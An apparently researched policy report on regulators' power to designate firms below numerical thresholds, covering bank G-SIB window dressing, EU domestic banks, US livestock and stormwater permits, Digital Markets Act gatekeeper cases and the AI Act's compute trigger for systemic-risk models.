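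The Committee had changed the formula before when scores were wrong for a whole group of banks. In 2013 it found that the hard-to-replace category affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. It capped the category at 500 points instead of adjusting each bank's score by hand.

Some evidence also supported the use of averages. Leverage rules, which limit a bank's total exposures relative to its capital, let EU banks report quarter-end figures, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. Aldasoro and colleagues, as summarised by Naylor and colleagues, found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. In 2019 the Committee began requiring banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions in their leverage reports.

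The choice of average changes the incentive. Suppose the example bank cuts its derivatives by €1.8 trillion for the last ten of the year's 250 business days, and nothing else changes.

| Reporting method | Weight of the December cut | Unrounded score |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | All | 129.2 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | One quarter | 130.5 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | One twelfth | 130.8 |
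| Daily average | One twenty-fifth | 130.8 |

The bank can escape with a single cut only under the year-end method. Under quarter-end averages it would have to cut four times a year, and under daily averages it would have to stay smaller all year. In the toy model, averaging raises k, the cost of shrinking, whereas a designation power raises p, the chance that shrinking won't help. Raising k is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to act against a particular bank.

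But averages don't remove the threshold. A bank that would otherwise score 131 could still permanently reduce its derivatives to score 129. The Committee would probably mind this less, since the surcharge is partly meant to encourage banks to become less important to the system.

### The industry's reply

GFMA, IIF and ISDA's *Consultation response* disputes both the evidence and the remedy. The three trade associations represent banks and derivatives dealers, which would bear the cost of new reporting, but some of their arguments are good.

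The associations offered other explanations for the year-end drop. Clients reduce their risk before the holidays, governments issue fewer bonds, and banks take part in regular "compression" rounds, in which they cancel contracts that offset each other. Compression lowers notional amounts without changing the banks' market risk much, and EU rules require firms with many contracts to consider it at least twice a year. The associations argued that compression makes the system safer and should not count as window dressing.

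These explanations account well for a general drop in December. They don't explain as easily why banks close to a bucket threshold began to cut more than others after 2016, unless those banks had unusual clients or took part in more compression for some unrelated reason. A bank could also time a useful compression round to lower its score. The associations are right that this is less objectionable than pausing its business for a week, because the cancelled contracts don't automatically come back in January.

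They noted that the repo results missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, which is consistent with the caution of Naylor and colleagues. They also complained that the derivatives model explains too little of the variation between banks. This objection is weaker, because a model can reliably estimate the effect of one cause even if many other things also affect banks' behaviour.

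GFMA, IIF and ISDA then used sample totals for the end of 2022 to calculate how much a bank would have to cut to lower its score by one point.

| Indicator | Cut needed to lose one point (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Total exposures | 51 |
| Cross-border claims | 25 |
| Assets with financial firms | 15 |
| Derivatives (notional) | 916 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 5 |
| Level 3 assets | 1 |

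The associations concluded that window dressing was a remote possibility, since no bank could realistically cut its exposures by €51 billion to lower its score by one point. The table shows that a bank 40 points above a threshold can't get below it by window dressing, but a bank two points above it can. The example bank needed a cut of less than two points, worth €5 billion of capital. One transaction can also count under several indicators. The associations themselves complained that derivatives enter the reporting template in four places, so cutting them may lower the score by more than the table suggests.

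The associations' strongest argument was that daily or monthly averages would require costly new systems, particularly in groups with many subsidiaries in different countries, whereas banks already produce the figures every quarter. Banks might have to use rough estimates, and errors would affect everyone's score because each bank's figures are part of the sample total. The associations also pointed out that the working paper studied only derivatives and repos, not the other indicators. For Level 3 assets, which are hard to trade quickly, frequent averages would probably add little.

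They proposed averages of four quarter-end values as a compromise. This would cost little and would keep the example bank on the list after a single cut in December. But banks already shrink at quarter-ends when a rule rewards it. The research that found a 25% year-end fall in EU banks' repo volumes also found a fall of about 12.5% at ordinary quarter-ends. Quarterly averages would make gaming more expensive, but might also spread the disruption from one date to four.

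### Where the proposal stands

The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on October 16, 2026, together with a consultation on the wider G-SIB method. The 2024 version had proposed that banks switch to the new reporting by January 2027, which the industry considered too soon. The amendments came too late to affect the 2026 list, which used end-2025 data.

The consultation could also reduce the number of banks that have to disclose their indicators. Banks with total exposures above €200 billion must now publish them even if they are outside the main sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, reports that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut the additional reporting group by 60%.

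This would leave supervisors and outsiders with less public data for spotting an important bank that the formula misses. The loss seems small for ordinary lenders, because €350 billion of exposures gave a bank only about 31 points for size at the end of 2024. It seems larger for specialists. A bank that holds securities for investors can be hard to replace even without a large balance sheet, and this is one of the cases where judgment would be most useful.

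### Domestic banks in the European Union

EU countries also identify banks that matter to their own economies, which EU law calls "other systemically important institutions". The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates bank regulators, set out a common method in its 2014 guidelines. The method combines a score similar to the Basel one with a much broader power to add banks by judgment.

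The EBA method has four categories, each worth 25% of the score: size, importance to the economy, cross-border activity and complexity, and connections to other financial firms. Importance covers domestic payments, deposits and loans. Authorities compare each bank with the national banking system, so a bank with an average share of 3.5% scores 350 points.

National authorities must designate every bank that scores at least 350 points, though they can move this cut-off anywhere between 275 and 425 to suit their banking system. After a supervisory assessment, they can also add a bank below the cut-off if it scores more than 4.5 points. An authority could designate a bank with about 0.1% of the national system if, for example, other banks depended on it for an unusual service.

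| | Basel method for global banks | EBA method for domestic banks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Sample of the world's largest banks | National banking system |
| Automatic cut-off | 130 points | 350 points, adjustable from 275 to 425 |
| Adding banks below the cut-off | Exceptional cases only | After a supervisory assessment, above 4.5 points |
| Who decides | FSB and national authorities, consulting the Committee | National authority |

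A bank that cut its score from 355 to 345, and so fell below the cut-off, could still be designated. The national authority would only have to show that the bank was important enough, not that the case was exceptional or that the bank had tried to avoid the cut-off. The authority could also lower the cut-off, although that would affect other banks too. It can use its judgment only to add banks, not to exempt one that scores above the cut-off.

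Authorities have more freedom over the consequences of designation. A G-SIB's bucket fixes its minimum surcharge, but EU law lets national authorities choose the buffer for a domestically important bank. A captured authority could therefore designate a bank, as the rules require, and then set its buffer very low.

Some banks are on both the global and domestic lists. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its domestic buffer will be 1.75% from January 2027 and 2% from January 2028, and that only the higher of the two buffers applies. Its global buffer will also rise to 2% in January 2028. Even if BNP Paribas shrank enough to return to bucket 2, the domestic rule would keep its buffer at 2%. Returning would still lower its required leverage ratio, which the move to bucket 3 raises from 3.85% to 4.10%. Overlapping rules can thus reduce a bank's incentive to game its score without any regulator singling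 it out.

In a 2019 working paper, Giuseppe Cappelletti and colleagues at the European Central Bank studied the effects of designation by comparing banks just above and just below the 350-point cut-off between 2014 and 2017. These banks should be similar in most respects, so differences in how they changed after designation probably come from the stricter tier. In the short term, designated banks lent less to households and financial firms, and shifted their business lending towards safer borrowers. In the medium term, designation had a limited effect on the amount they lent.

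These results suggest that entering the tier imposes a real burden at first, which gives banks near the cut-off a reason to avoid it, and that designation makes banks somewhat more careful. But the comparison is less reliable if banks can fine-tune their scores, since the banks just below the cut-off would then include those that had worked hardest to stay there. Designation by judgment also complicates the comparison, because some banks below 350 points are in the stricter tier, and authorities chose them for being unusual.

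## Livestock farms and stormwater sites designated under the US Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, and its regulations let regulators designate livestock farms below a numerical trigger, much as EU authorities can add a domestic bank that scores below 350 points. Regulators have a similar power over rainwater that runs off private land. An official must visit a farm before designating it, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate thousands of properties at once for their runoff, and outsiders can petition it to do so.

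### The animal-number triggers

The livestock rules cover farms that confine and feed animals for at least 45 days a year in lots or buildings where no crops or grass grow. Such a farm needs a permit to discharge pollutants if it falls into the stricter tier, "concentrated animal feeding operations". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Concentrated animal feeding operations* sets separate numerical thresholds for each kind of animal.

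| Animal | Large farm | Medium farm |
|---|---|---|
| Mature dairy cows | 700 or more | 200–699 |
| Other cattle, except veal calves | 1,000 or more | 300–999 |
| Pigs of 55 pounds (25 kg) or more | 2,500 or more | 750–2,499 |
| Pigs under 55 pounds | 10,000 or more | 3,000–9,999 |
| Turkeys | 55,000 or more | 16,500–54,999 |
| Chickens other than laying hens, without liquid manure handling | 125,000 or more | 37,500–124,999 |

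Large farms are in the stricter tier automatically. A medium farm is in it only if its waste has a direct route to a river or other federally protected water. The route can be a man-made ditch, flushing system or similar device, or a stream that crosses the farm or touches the confined animals.

Farms under common ownership count as one if they adjoin or share a waste system, so a farmer can't stay below a trigger by splitting a herd between two companies on neighbouring plots. However, regulators compare the number of each kind of animal with its own trigger, so a farm with 2,400 large pigs and 600 dairy cows does not count as a large farm.

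### When a regulator can designate a smaller farm

A regulator can designate any smaller feeding operation that it finds to be a "significant contributor of pollutants" to protected waters. The regulation gives no figure for "significant". The regulator must consider the size of the farm, how much waste reaches the water, how close the water is and how the waste gets there. It must also consider slope, vegetation, rainfall and anything else it finds relevant.

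Before designating a farm, the regulator must inspect it in person and conclude that it should and could be regulated through a permit. A regulator can designate the smallest farms only if their waste reaches water by one of the direct routes that bring a medium farm into the tier automatically. For large pigs, the rules are as follows.

| Number of pigs | Direct route to water | No direct route |
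|---|---|---|
| 2,500 or more | Automatic | Automatic |
| 750–2,499 | Automatic | By designation only |
| Under 750 | By designation only | Never |

A regulator could designate a farm with 2,499 pigs if rain regularly washes manure from its yard across a sloping field into a creek, even without finding a ditch or a pipe.

In states with an approved permit program, the state normally decides whether to designate a farm. Even if the state declines to act, the EPA can designate a farm there only if the farm's pollution contributes to an existing problem in the waters of a downstream or neighbouring state, or of Indian country.

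### Hog farms just below 2,500

In *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), US Department of Agriculture economists Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key found that farmers stay small to avoid the stricter tier, mainly by opening new farms just below the trigger rather than by shrinking existing ones.

The study used a 2003 rule change that increased the burden on large farms. Before then, a large farm could avoid a permit by stating that it would discharge waste only in a major storm. The EPA then required all large farms to apply for permits and to spread no more manure than their soil and crops could use. To comply, some farms would have to rent more land or pay to haul manure away. The trigger for large pigs stayed at 2,500 animals, so any new cluster of farms just below it would probably be a response to the stricter rules.

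In a preliminary version of the study, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (2010), Sneeringer and Key used individual farm records from the 1997, 2002 and 2007 national farm censuses. They included only farms that raise pigs to market weight and keep no breeding stock, because almost all the pigs on such farms weigh at least 55 pounds and so count toward the 2,500-pig trigger. They sorted the farms into size classes 100 pigs wide and used a fitted curve to measure the bunching at 2,400 to 2,499 pigs.

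A standard modern hog barn holds 1,200 pigs, so many farmers with two barns would have 2,400 pigs even without the trigger. Sneeringer and Key therefore also measured the excess at 1,200 and 3,600 pigs, and subtracted the average of the two from the excess at 2,400.

Suppose the curve predicts that 1% of farms have 2,400 to 2,499 pigs, but 4% do. That is an excess of three percentage points. If the excess at 1,200 and 3,600 is one point each, two points remain that barn sizes don't explain. If another 38% of farms are above the trigger, the avoidance rate is 2 / (2 + 38), or 5% of the farms that would otherwise face the stricter rules. (These percentages are invented.)

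The share of farms just below the trigger rose between 2002 and 2007, while the shares at 1,200 and 3,600 animals did not. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) estimated that 8% of potentially regulated farms near the trigger avoided the rules in 2007, and up to 23% in some states. The preliminary version estimated 4.6% to 7.6%. The lower figure, about 153 farms, accounts for the standard barn size.

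This is much less bunching than in Colombian public purchasing, where buyers only have to write down a lower estimate. A hog farmer who stays below the trigger has to raise fewer pigs, and larger farms usually have lower costs per pig. The barn size may still make avoidance easier for newcomers, who can build two barns instead of three, while a farmer who has three would have to leave much of the third empty. This may be why most of the avoidance came from new farms.

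The preliminary version also found that farms in states with clear bunching grew 23% to 28% less than farms elsewhere, after allowing for earlier trends. This result is harder to interpret because Sneeringer and Key used bunching to identify the states where the rules were costly. Some of the slower growth may have been farms stopping at 2,400 pigs.

Nene (2013) found that in the ten largest hog-producing states, stricter regulation reduced the number of large farms but had little effect on small ones. *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2024) found that the rules lowered ammonia concentrations downstream of large hog farms in Iowa by 6% to 9%. Farms that stay below the trigger can avoid making whatever changes produced this improvement. But a farmer who keeps 2,400 pigs instead of 3,600 also produces about a third less manure, so the river may not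 be worse off. Kaplow makes the same point about firms that cut output to stay exempt.

### How often regulators use the power

There is no readily available national count of the farms that regulators have designated, so it's uncertain how often they use this power. The rules give some reasons to expect few designations. Regulators have to inspect each farm before designating it, and each designation covers only one farm. Farms below the triggers also don't have to report to the permit program, so regulators may not know where they all are or which ones pollute.

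Some states may also be reluctant to designate farms. Michigan received permission to run its own permit program in 1973, but for decades it relied on farmers to follow good practices without permits. According to Sneeringer and Key, it adopted a permit program for livestock only in 2002, after legal pressure from the EPA. Because Michigan hesitated to require permits even from its largest farms, it is unlikely to have sought out smaller ones to designate.

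In 2008, after lawsuits from both industry and environmental groups, the EPA stopped requiring every large farm to apply for a permit, though it strengthened the rules on manure. A farm still needs a permit if it discharges. But if regulators must find out which large farms are discharging, they have less time to inspect smaller ones.

### Did the power deter anyone?

Regulators could already designate smaller farms when the bunching appeared in 2007. The farms with 2,400 to 2,499 pigs were in the size range where the power to designate has the fewest restrictions. Their owners evidently thought designation was unlikely or a risk worth taking.

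The toy model, in which firms shrink whenever k·d² < (1 − p)C, helps to explain why a heavier burden could cause bunching despite the power. If the 2003 rules quadrupled the burden, C, and the probability of designation, p, had been zero, farms would be willing to shrink from twice as far above the trigger. To keep that distance unchanged, regulators would have had to raise p to 0.75, designating three out of every four farms that stayed below the trigger to avoid the rules. This would take a huge effort, because every farm would need an inspection.

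This evidence is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the designation power. Every farm in the study was subject to that power, so the study had no comparison group, and the bunching might have been larger without the power. A well-run farm with 2,400 pigs may also pollute too little for a regulator to designate it, whatever the owner's reason for choosing that size.

A better test would compare states that designate farms often with states that rarely do. This looks promising because avoidance differs widely between states. However, Sneeringer and Key had no data on enforcement, and a researcher would also need to know how many farms each state had designated.

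### Designating runoff by the thousand

Rain running off roofs, roads and car parks carries oil, rubbish, animal waste and other pollutants into rivers. The Clean Water Act requires permits for some of this stormwater, including runoff from certain industrial sites, construction sites and city drains. The EPA or a state can also require a permit for other stormwater. Lawyers call this power residual designation because it covers the discharges left outside the categories that automatically need a permit.

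EPA's *Eastern Massachusetts Stormwater Petitions* (2025) sets out the legal test. A regulator can designate a discharge if it contributes to a violation of a water quality standard or is a significant source of pollutants. The regulations also allow designation when a river's total maximum daily load shows that the stormwater needs controls. A total maximum daily load caps how much of a pollutant the river can receive and divides that amount among the pollutant's sources.

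Unlike the power over farms, the stormwater power lets the regulator designate a whole category of discharges within a geographic area without inspecting each property. It also lets outsiders petition for a designation, and the regulator must make a final decision within 90 days.

Under the stormwater rules, a regulator has to answer an environmental group's petition for designation, and the group can sue if it doesn't. Companies can still lobby against designation, but the regulator can't avoid scrutiny as easily by never opening a case. The livestock regulation sets out no petition procedure.

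### The Boston rivers

The largest test of this power so far concerns the Charles, Mystic and Neponset rivers, which flow into Boston Harbor. Pollution budgets from 2007 and 2011 identified stormwater as the main source of phosphorus in the Charles, where it feeds toxic algal blooms. City drains already had permits, but much of the runoff came from private land. The Charles River Watershed Association's *Curbing Stormwater Pollution* cites an EPA estimate that large paved properties such as malls make up 20% of the watershed but cause up to half of its stormwater pollution.

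In May 2019 the association and the Conservation Law Foundation, another environmental group, petitioned the EPA to require permits for commercial, industrial, institutional and multi-family residential properties of at least one acre near the Charles. The foundation filed similar petitions for the other two rivers in August 2020, mainly because of bacteria.

The EPA answered in September 2022, 40 months after the first petition. It agreed to designate properties near all three rivers, but fewer than the groups had asked for. It left out apartment buildings and counted only hard surfaces, such as roofs and parking lots, towards the one-acre minimum. About 3,500 owners would need permits. Lawyers from Beveridge & Diamond, writing in the National Law Review, noted that no regulator had tried to use the power over such a broad area and so many kinds of property.

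The one-acre minimum is itself a new trigger. An owner with 1.02 acres of roof and asphalt could avoid designation by turning half a dozen parking spaces into lawn. This would slightly reduce the runoff, but the remaining 0.99 acres would need no further controls. Designating a category is faster than judging 3,500 properties one by one, but it again lets owners escape regulation by dropping just below a threshold, which case-by-case designation prevents.

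Designation did not immediately impose any duties, because the EPA still had to write the permit. The groups asked the EPA to issue it within six months, and the agency replied that it couldn't meet that deadline. The groups sued in November 2022, arguing that the EPA had failed to issue permits on time. The federal court in Massachusetts paused the case until September 2024, and then until November 29, 2024, to let the EPA finish a draft.

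The EPA published the draft on October 31, 2024, about a month before the pause was due to end. The Conservation Law Foundation's *CLF, CRWA Lawsuit Leads to Federal Permit to Reduce Pollution* (2024) credits the lawsuit. The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up the draft, though the EPA had already held outreach meetings about the permit that year and might eventually have published a draft without it.

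The draft permit would require owners to take steps such as sweeping their car parks more often or building rain gardens, which let water soak into the ground. The foundation complained that the draft allowed 11 years before the rivers would improve significantly. Even if the EPA had issued the final permit in 2025, that would have been about 2036, 17 years after the first petition.

The EPA also reopened the question of whether to designate the properties at all. It republished the designation as a preliminary decision alongside the draft and invited comments on both. This gave the owners a fair chance to object before they had to spend any money, but it also meant that the designation was still not final more than five years after the first petition.

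City governments' permits require them to cut phosphorus across their whole area, including phosphorus from private land. According to the EPA, permits for large private properties would make this easier by shifting some of the work to the owners. If the EPA drops the designation, local taxpayers will probably pay for more of the clean-up.

The comment period closed on March 17, 2025, after a new administration had taken office. The EPA itself issues stormwater permits in Massachusetts, so a change in federal priorities can stop a permit. Massachusetts Rivers Alliance's *Stormwater Spotlight Part 2* warned in early 2025 that the EPA might never issue the final permit, in which case the groups could go back to court.

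EPA's *2025 Updates* (2025), last revised in November 2025, lists no final permit and no activity after April, when the agency posted the public comments. It's unclear whether the permit or the lawsuit moved forward in 2026. WBUR's *Boston's rivers struggle with pollution amid increased rainfall* (2026) reported in May that the three rivers' water quality grades had slipped slightly. The head of the Charles River Watershed Association said progress had stalled and called for investment in reducing stormwater runoff.

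## Apple's iPadOS and cloud services under the EU Digital Markets Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has a power over large digital platforms similar to the EPA's over properties near Boston's rivers. After designating those properties, the EPA still had to write the permit that would give their owners duties, whereas the Digital Markets Act already contains the duties, which begin six months after designation. The Commission has completed one such case, on the operating system of Apple's iPad. As of early December 2026, it had not announced its decisions in two others, on the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft.

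### The three conditions

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions, and the law presumes that it meets each condition when it reaches the corresponding numerical thresholds.

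| Condition | Numbers that raise the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
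| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the quantitative thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it. The law allows the company to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper only "exceptionally", with arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question.

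Companies have avoided designation more often than that wording suggests. The Commission decided not to designate Microsoft for its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, according to its report for 2024, available from EU Monitor. In February 2026 it also declined to designate Apple Ads and Apple Maps, although Apple had notified it that both met the numerical thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission can therefore designate services below the thresholds and decline to designate those above them, unlike the EU authorities that can add a domestic bank to the stricter tier but can't exempt one above the cut-off.

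### Designating a company that misses the numbers

Article 3(8) of the DMA tells the Commission to designate any company that meets all three conditions but misses at least one of the numbers. The Commission must consider whichever of these factors are relevant:

- the company's size and market position
- how many businesses and end users the service has
- network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, and advantages from holding data
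- the benefits of operating on a large scale or across several services
- how hard it is for users to switch
- whether the company can use one business to strengthen another, for example by subsidising it or combining their data
- other structural features of the business or service.

The Commission must also take account of foreseeable developments, such as a planned merger. The law does not assign weights to the factors, and neither does the list that the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) applies to insurers. But the Commission mostly examines a market position that already exists, which is much easier to check than the damage FSOC had to estimate from a hypothetical collapse of a company like MetLife.

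The Commission formally has little choice about the result, because it "shall" designate a company that meets the conditions. Its discretion is over which services to investigate. It must check at least once a year whether new companies meet the conditions, but the law provides only that it "may" open a market investigation, the procedure that leads to a designation under Article 3(8).

The Commission opens an investigation with a formal decision that states the date, the issue and the purpose. It should try to send the company its preliminary findings within six months and to finish within 12. The company can reply to the findings, and a committee of member states' representatives gives an opinion before the final decision. If a company persistently refuses to cooperate, the Commission can designate it based on the facts it has. If a company is not yet entrenched but soon will be, the Commission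 can impose only some of the stricter tier's duties.

Companies can predict designation under the Digital Markets Act better than under the US processes. The Act sets out the test, whereas FSOC keeps rewriting its guidance. The Commission's time limits run from the day it opens the case, while FSOC's start only when it formally proposes a designation. The Federal Reserve has no timetable for orders about individual mid-sized banks. The Commission must also name the particular service it considers an important gateway, so Apple's duties for one product don't automatically extend to its others. However, the Commission's time limits are only targets, and the Act attaches no consequence to missing them.

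### Staying below the numbers

Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up a service, by contract, technology or any other means, to stay below the numerical thresholds. If the Commission suspects such a split, it can demand information about it and can still designate the company as if the service had reached the thresholds.

A company can still leave the tier if its user numbers actually fall. In 2023 the Commission designated Meta for Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods. Meta removed business users from the service and asked the Commission in March 2024 to lift the designation. The Commission did so in April 2025, after concluding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. One year below the threshold was enough, although the presumption of a durable position requires three years above it.

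Meta got Marketplace out of DMA regulation by dropping below a numerical trigger, but this also removed most of the reason for regulating it, since few businesses still used it to reach customers. The sellers Meta removed lost a place to sell, although the DMA exists partly to protect businesses like theirs.

### The iPadOS case

On September 5, 2023, the Commission designated Apple for the iPhone's operating system, the Safari browser and the App Store. On the same day, it opened an investigation into iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025). iPadOS had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which put it below the end-user threshold.

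*EU Says Apple iPadOS Must Comply With Digital Markets Act* (iClarified, 2024) reports the Commission's findings. iPadOS had 11 times the required number of business users, which implies roughly 110,000. Its number of end users was close to the trigger, and the Commission expected it to rise. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in. For example, an iPad owner who buys a different tablet may have to pay for her apps again, and a developer who leaves iPadOS loses every customer who uses only an iPad.

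The business-user count is the most persuasive of these findings. The presumption requires both user numbers, so a large excess in one can't make up for a small shortfall in the other. A service with 45 million end users and 10,000 business users raises the presumption, but one with 44 million and 110,000 doesn't, even though far more businesses depend on it. Lock-in is less distinctive, because almost any operating system with its own apps has some.

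Expected growth mattered because the presumption of a durable position required three years above the user threshold. If iPadOS had passed 45 million end users in 2024, it would also have had to exceed that number in 2025 and 2026 for the presumption to apply. The Federal Reserve's four-quarter average similarly delayed stricter rules for Silicon Valley Bank, though by much less. Article 3(8) let the Commission act before iPadOS met the three-year requirement, at the risk that the Commission's growth forecast would prove wrong.

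The legislators who set the threshold at 45 million users also wrote Article 3(8) for services that fall below it. To contest the designation of iPadOS, Apple would therefore need to show that it was not an important gateway, not just that it had too few users. The Commission's annual report for 2025 lists Apple's court challenges over the App Store, iMessage and a duty to open its systems to other companies' products, but none over the designation of iPadOS.

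There is also no sign that Apple kept iPadOS small on purpose. It gave the iPad's operating system a separate name in 2019, before the Commission proposed the DMA, and it had a commercial reason to sell more iPads.

The committee of member states supported the designation on March 20, 2024, and the Commission adopted it on April 29. Pinsent Masons noted that the case took just under eight months, well within the 12-month target. Apple's duties for iPadOS began on November 4, 2024. They include letting users choose their default browser, allowing other app stores, and giving headphones and smart pens effective access to iPadOS features, according to the European Commission's *Apple's operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (2024).

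Apple's duties for the iPhone had begun on March 7 of that year. Because iPadOS missed one number, it stayed out of the stricter tier for about eight months longer, a short delay for a designation power. In the toy model, suppose the burden of 100 is spread evenly over ten years and k = 1. If every company just below the number could expect designation eight months late, only companies up to 2.6 units above the number would shrink to get below it, compared with 10 units if the regulator had no such power. If the chance of that late designation were 50%, the range would be 7.3 units.

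The chance that a service below the thresholds will be designated is hard to estimate, because companies don't have to notify the Commission of such services. At the end of 2025, the Commission supervised 23 services under the DMA, and only iPadOS had been brought in through Article 3(8).

### Why cloud services miss the numbers

The next cases came 19 months later, on November 18, 2025, when the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. According to EUbusiness, the Commission reasoned that recent studies of cloud markets indicated that both hold very strong positions.

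iPadOS narrowly missed a number that suited it reasonably well. For cloud services, the number itself is a poor measure. Under the DMA, a business user is someone who uses a service to provide goods or services to end users, and anyone else who uses it is an end user. This works for an app store, where developers and phone owners both use the store. But suppose a bank runs its app on Amazon's servers. The bank is a business user of AWS, while its three million customers deal only with the bank and may have no idea whose servers it rents. If they don't count as users of AWS, a cloud service could support thousands of such businesses and never come close to 45 million end users.

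Legislators put cloud computing on the DMA's list of services, so they evidently wanted the law to be able to cover it. Article 3(8) lets the Commission act without waiting for them to agree on a better threshold. This use of the power is not a response to threshold gaming, because neither company had to do anything to stay below the threshold.

The Commission sent Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary findings on June 25, 2026, about a month after its six-month target. It set out its reasons in the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). Both companies are already gatekeepers for other services, which it treated as evidence of their impact on the internal market. AWS and Azure are the largest and second largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for many years. The Commission also cited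 their turnover, their investment, the high cost of switching away from them, and their artificial intelligence tools and partnerships, which it considers decisive for many customers choosing a cloud provider. (It has a separate power over AI models themselves.)

These findings are stronger evidence that the cloud providers hold an entrenched position than that their services are an important gateway. An app store can stand between a developer and phone owners who want its app, whereas a bank that moves its app to another cloud provider keeps its customers, however expensive the move. The Commission could answer that a business that can't afford to switch cloud providers depends on its provider just as heavily as a developer depends on an app store. In its final decisions, the Commission will need to explain carefully why the findings establish a gateway, because that is the point most likely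 to be challenged in court.

### The companies' objections

Amazon objected that the Commission had ignored the wide choice of cloud services in Europe, and that designation would discourage investment. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, that Amazon also argued that the EU already regulates the cloud through the Data Act. A wide choice helps new customers more than those who would find it expensive to leave their current provider.

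The point about overlapping laws is stronger. From January 12, 2027, the Data Act bans charges for switching cloud providers, and switching costs are among the Commission's main reasons for designation. Since the Commission must consider foreseeable developments, it should explain how much lock-in it expects to remain after that date. A good deal of lock-in will probably remain, because customers may have to rewrite software and retrain staff even if switching is free.

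Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and of Gemini, Google's AI model. Google Cloud is the world's third largest provider, according to RTÉ, and Google would benefit if only its two larger competitors faced stricter rules. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but Edward DeMarco raised much the same concern when FSOC designated Prudential but not most of its competitors. A numerical trigger would have applied the same measure to all three cloud providers. The Commission could investigate Google later, but that would take perhaps another year, during which the three would face different rules.

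Politics could influence the result either way. RTÉ reported that the investigations opened amid tension with US President Donald Trump, who had sided with American technology companies against EU regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, supported the preliminary findings by saying that cloud markets should secure Europe's "tech sovereignty". None of the three conditions concerns a company's nationality, so such remarks make it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to argue that the Commission wants to help their European competitors.

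### Waiting for a decision

In early October, Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision and planned to designate AWS and Azure the following month. The 12-month target passed on November 18 without an announcement. On December 6, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect designation, but the Commission had not confirmed it. The delay might be due to American pressure or to the work of answering two large companies' objections.

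The duties may also change. In November 2025 the Commission opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power* gives an 18-month timeline for the final report, which would make it due in May 2027. If the Commission designates AWS and Azure in December 2026, they will have to comply by June 2027, about a month after a report that could recommend different rules. MetLife had a similar complaint in 2014, when FSOC designated it before the Federal Reserve had written the rules for insurers. Unlike MetLife, Amazon and Microsoft can start preparing for the current duties, which are already in the law.

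## The European Commission's power to designate AI models with systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can place an AI model in a stricter tier even if the developer used less training compute than the automatic threshold. The stricter tier's duties begin on the day the Commission informs the company, whereas the Digital Markets Act gives a company six months to prepare after a designation. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any such designation under the AI Act.

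### Two routes into the tier

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act covers these models and places those with "systemic risk" in a stricter tier. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

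The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, gives two routes into the tier:

1. The model has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).
2. The Commission decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the first route.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the trigger. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is above the trigger, though the two versions would probably have nearly the same abilities.

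High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it expects this level to change as AI improves.

In practice, a model below the 10^25 trigger can enter the stricter tier only if the Commission designates it under the second route. Read literally, the first route could also cover a very capable model trained with any amount of compute, because the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption, but the Commission has apparently not adopted any other test for high-impact capabilities. The Commission confirms in a published set of answers that providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, don't have to notify it of models below the trigger or meet the tier's safety duties for them unless it designates them.

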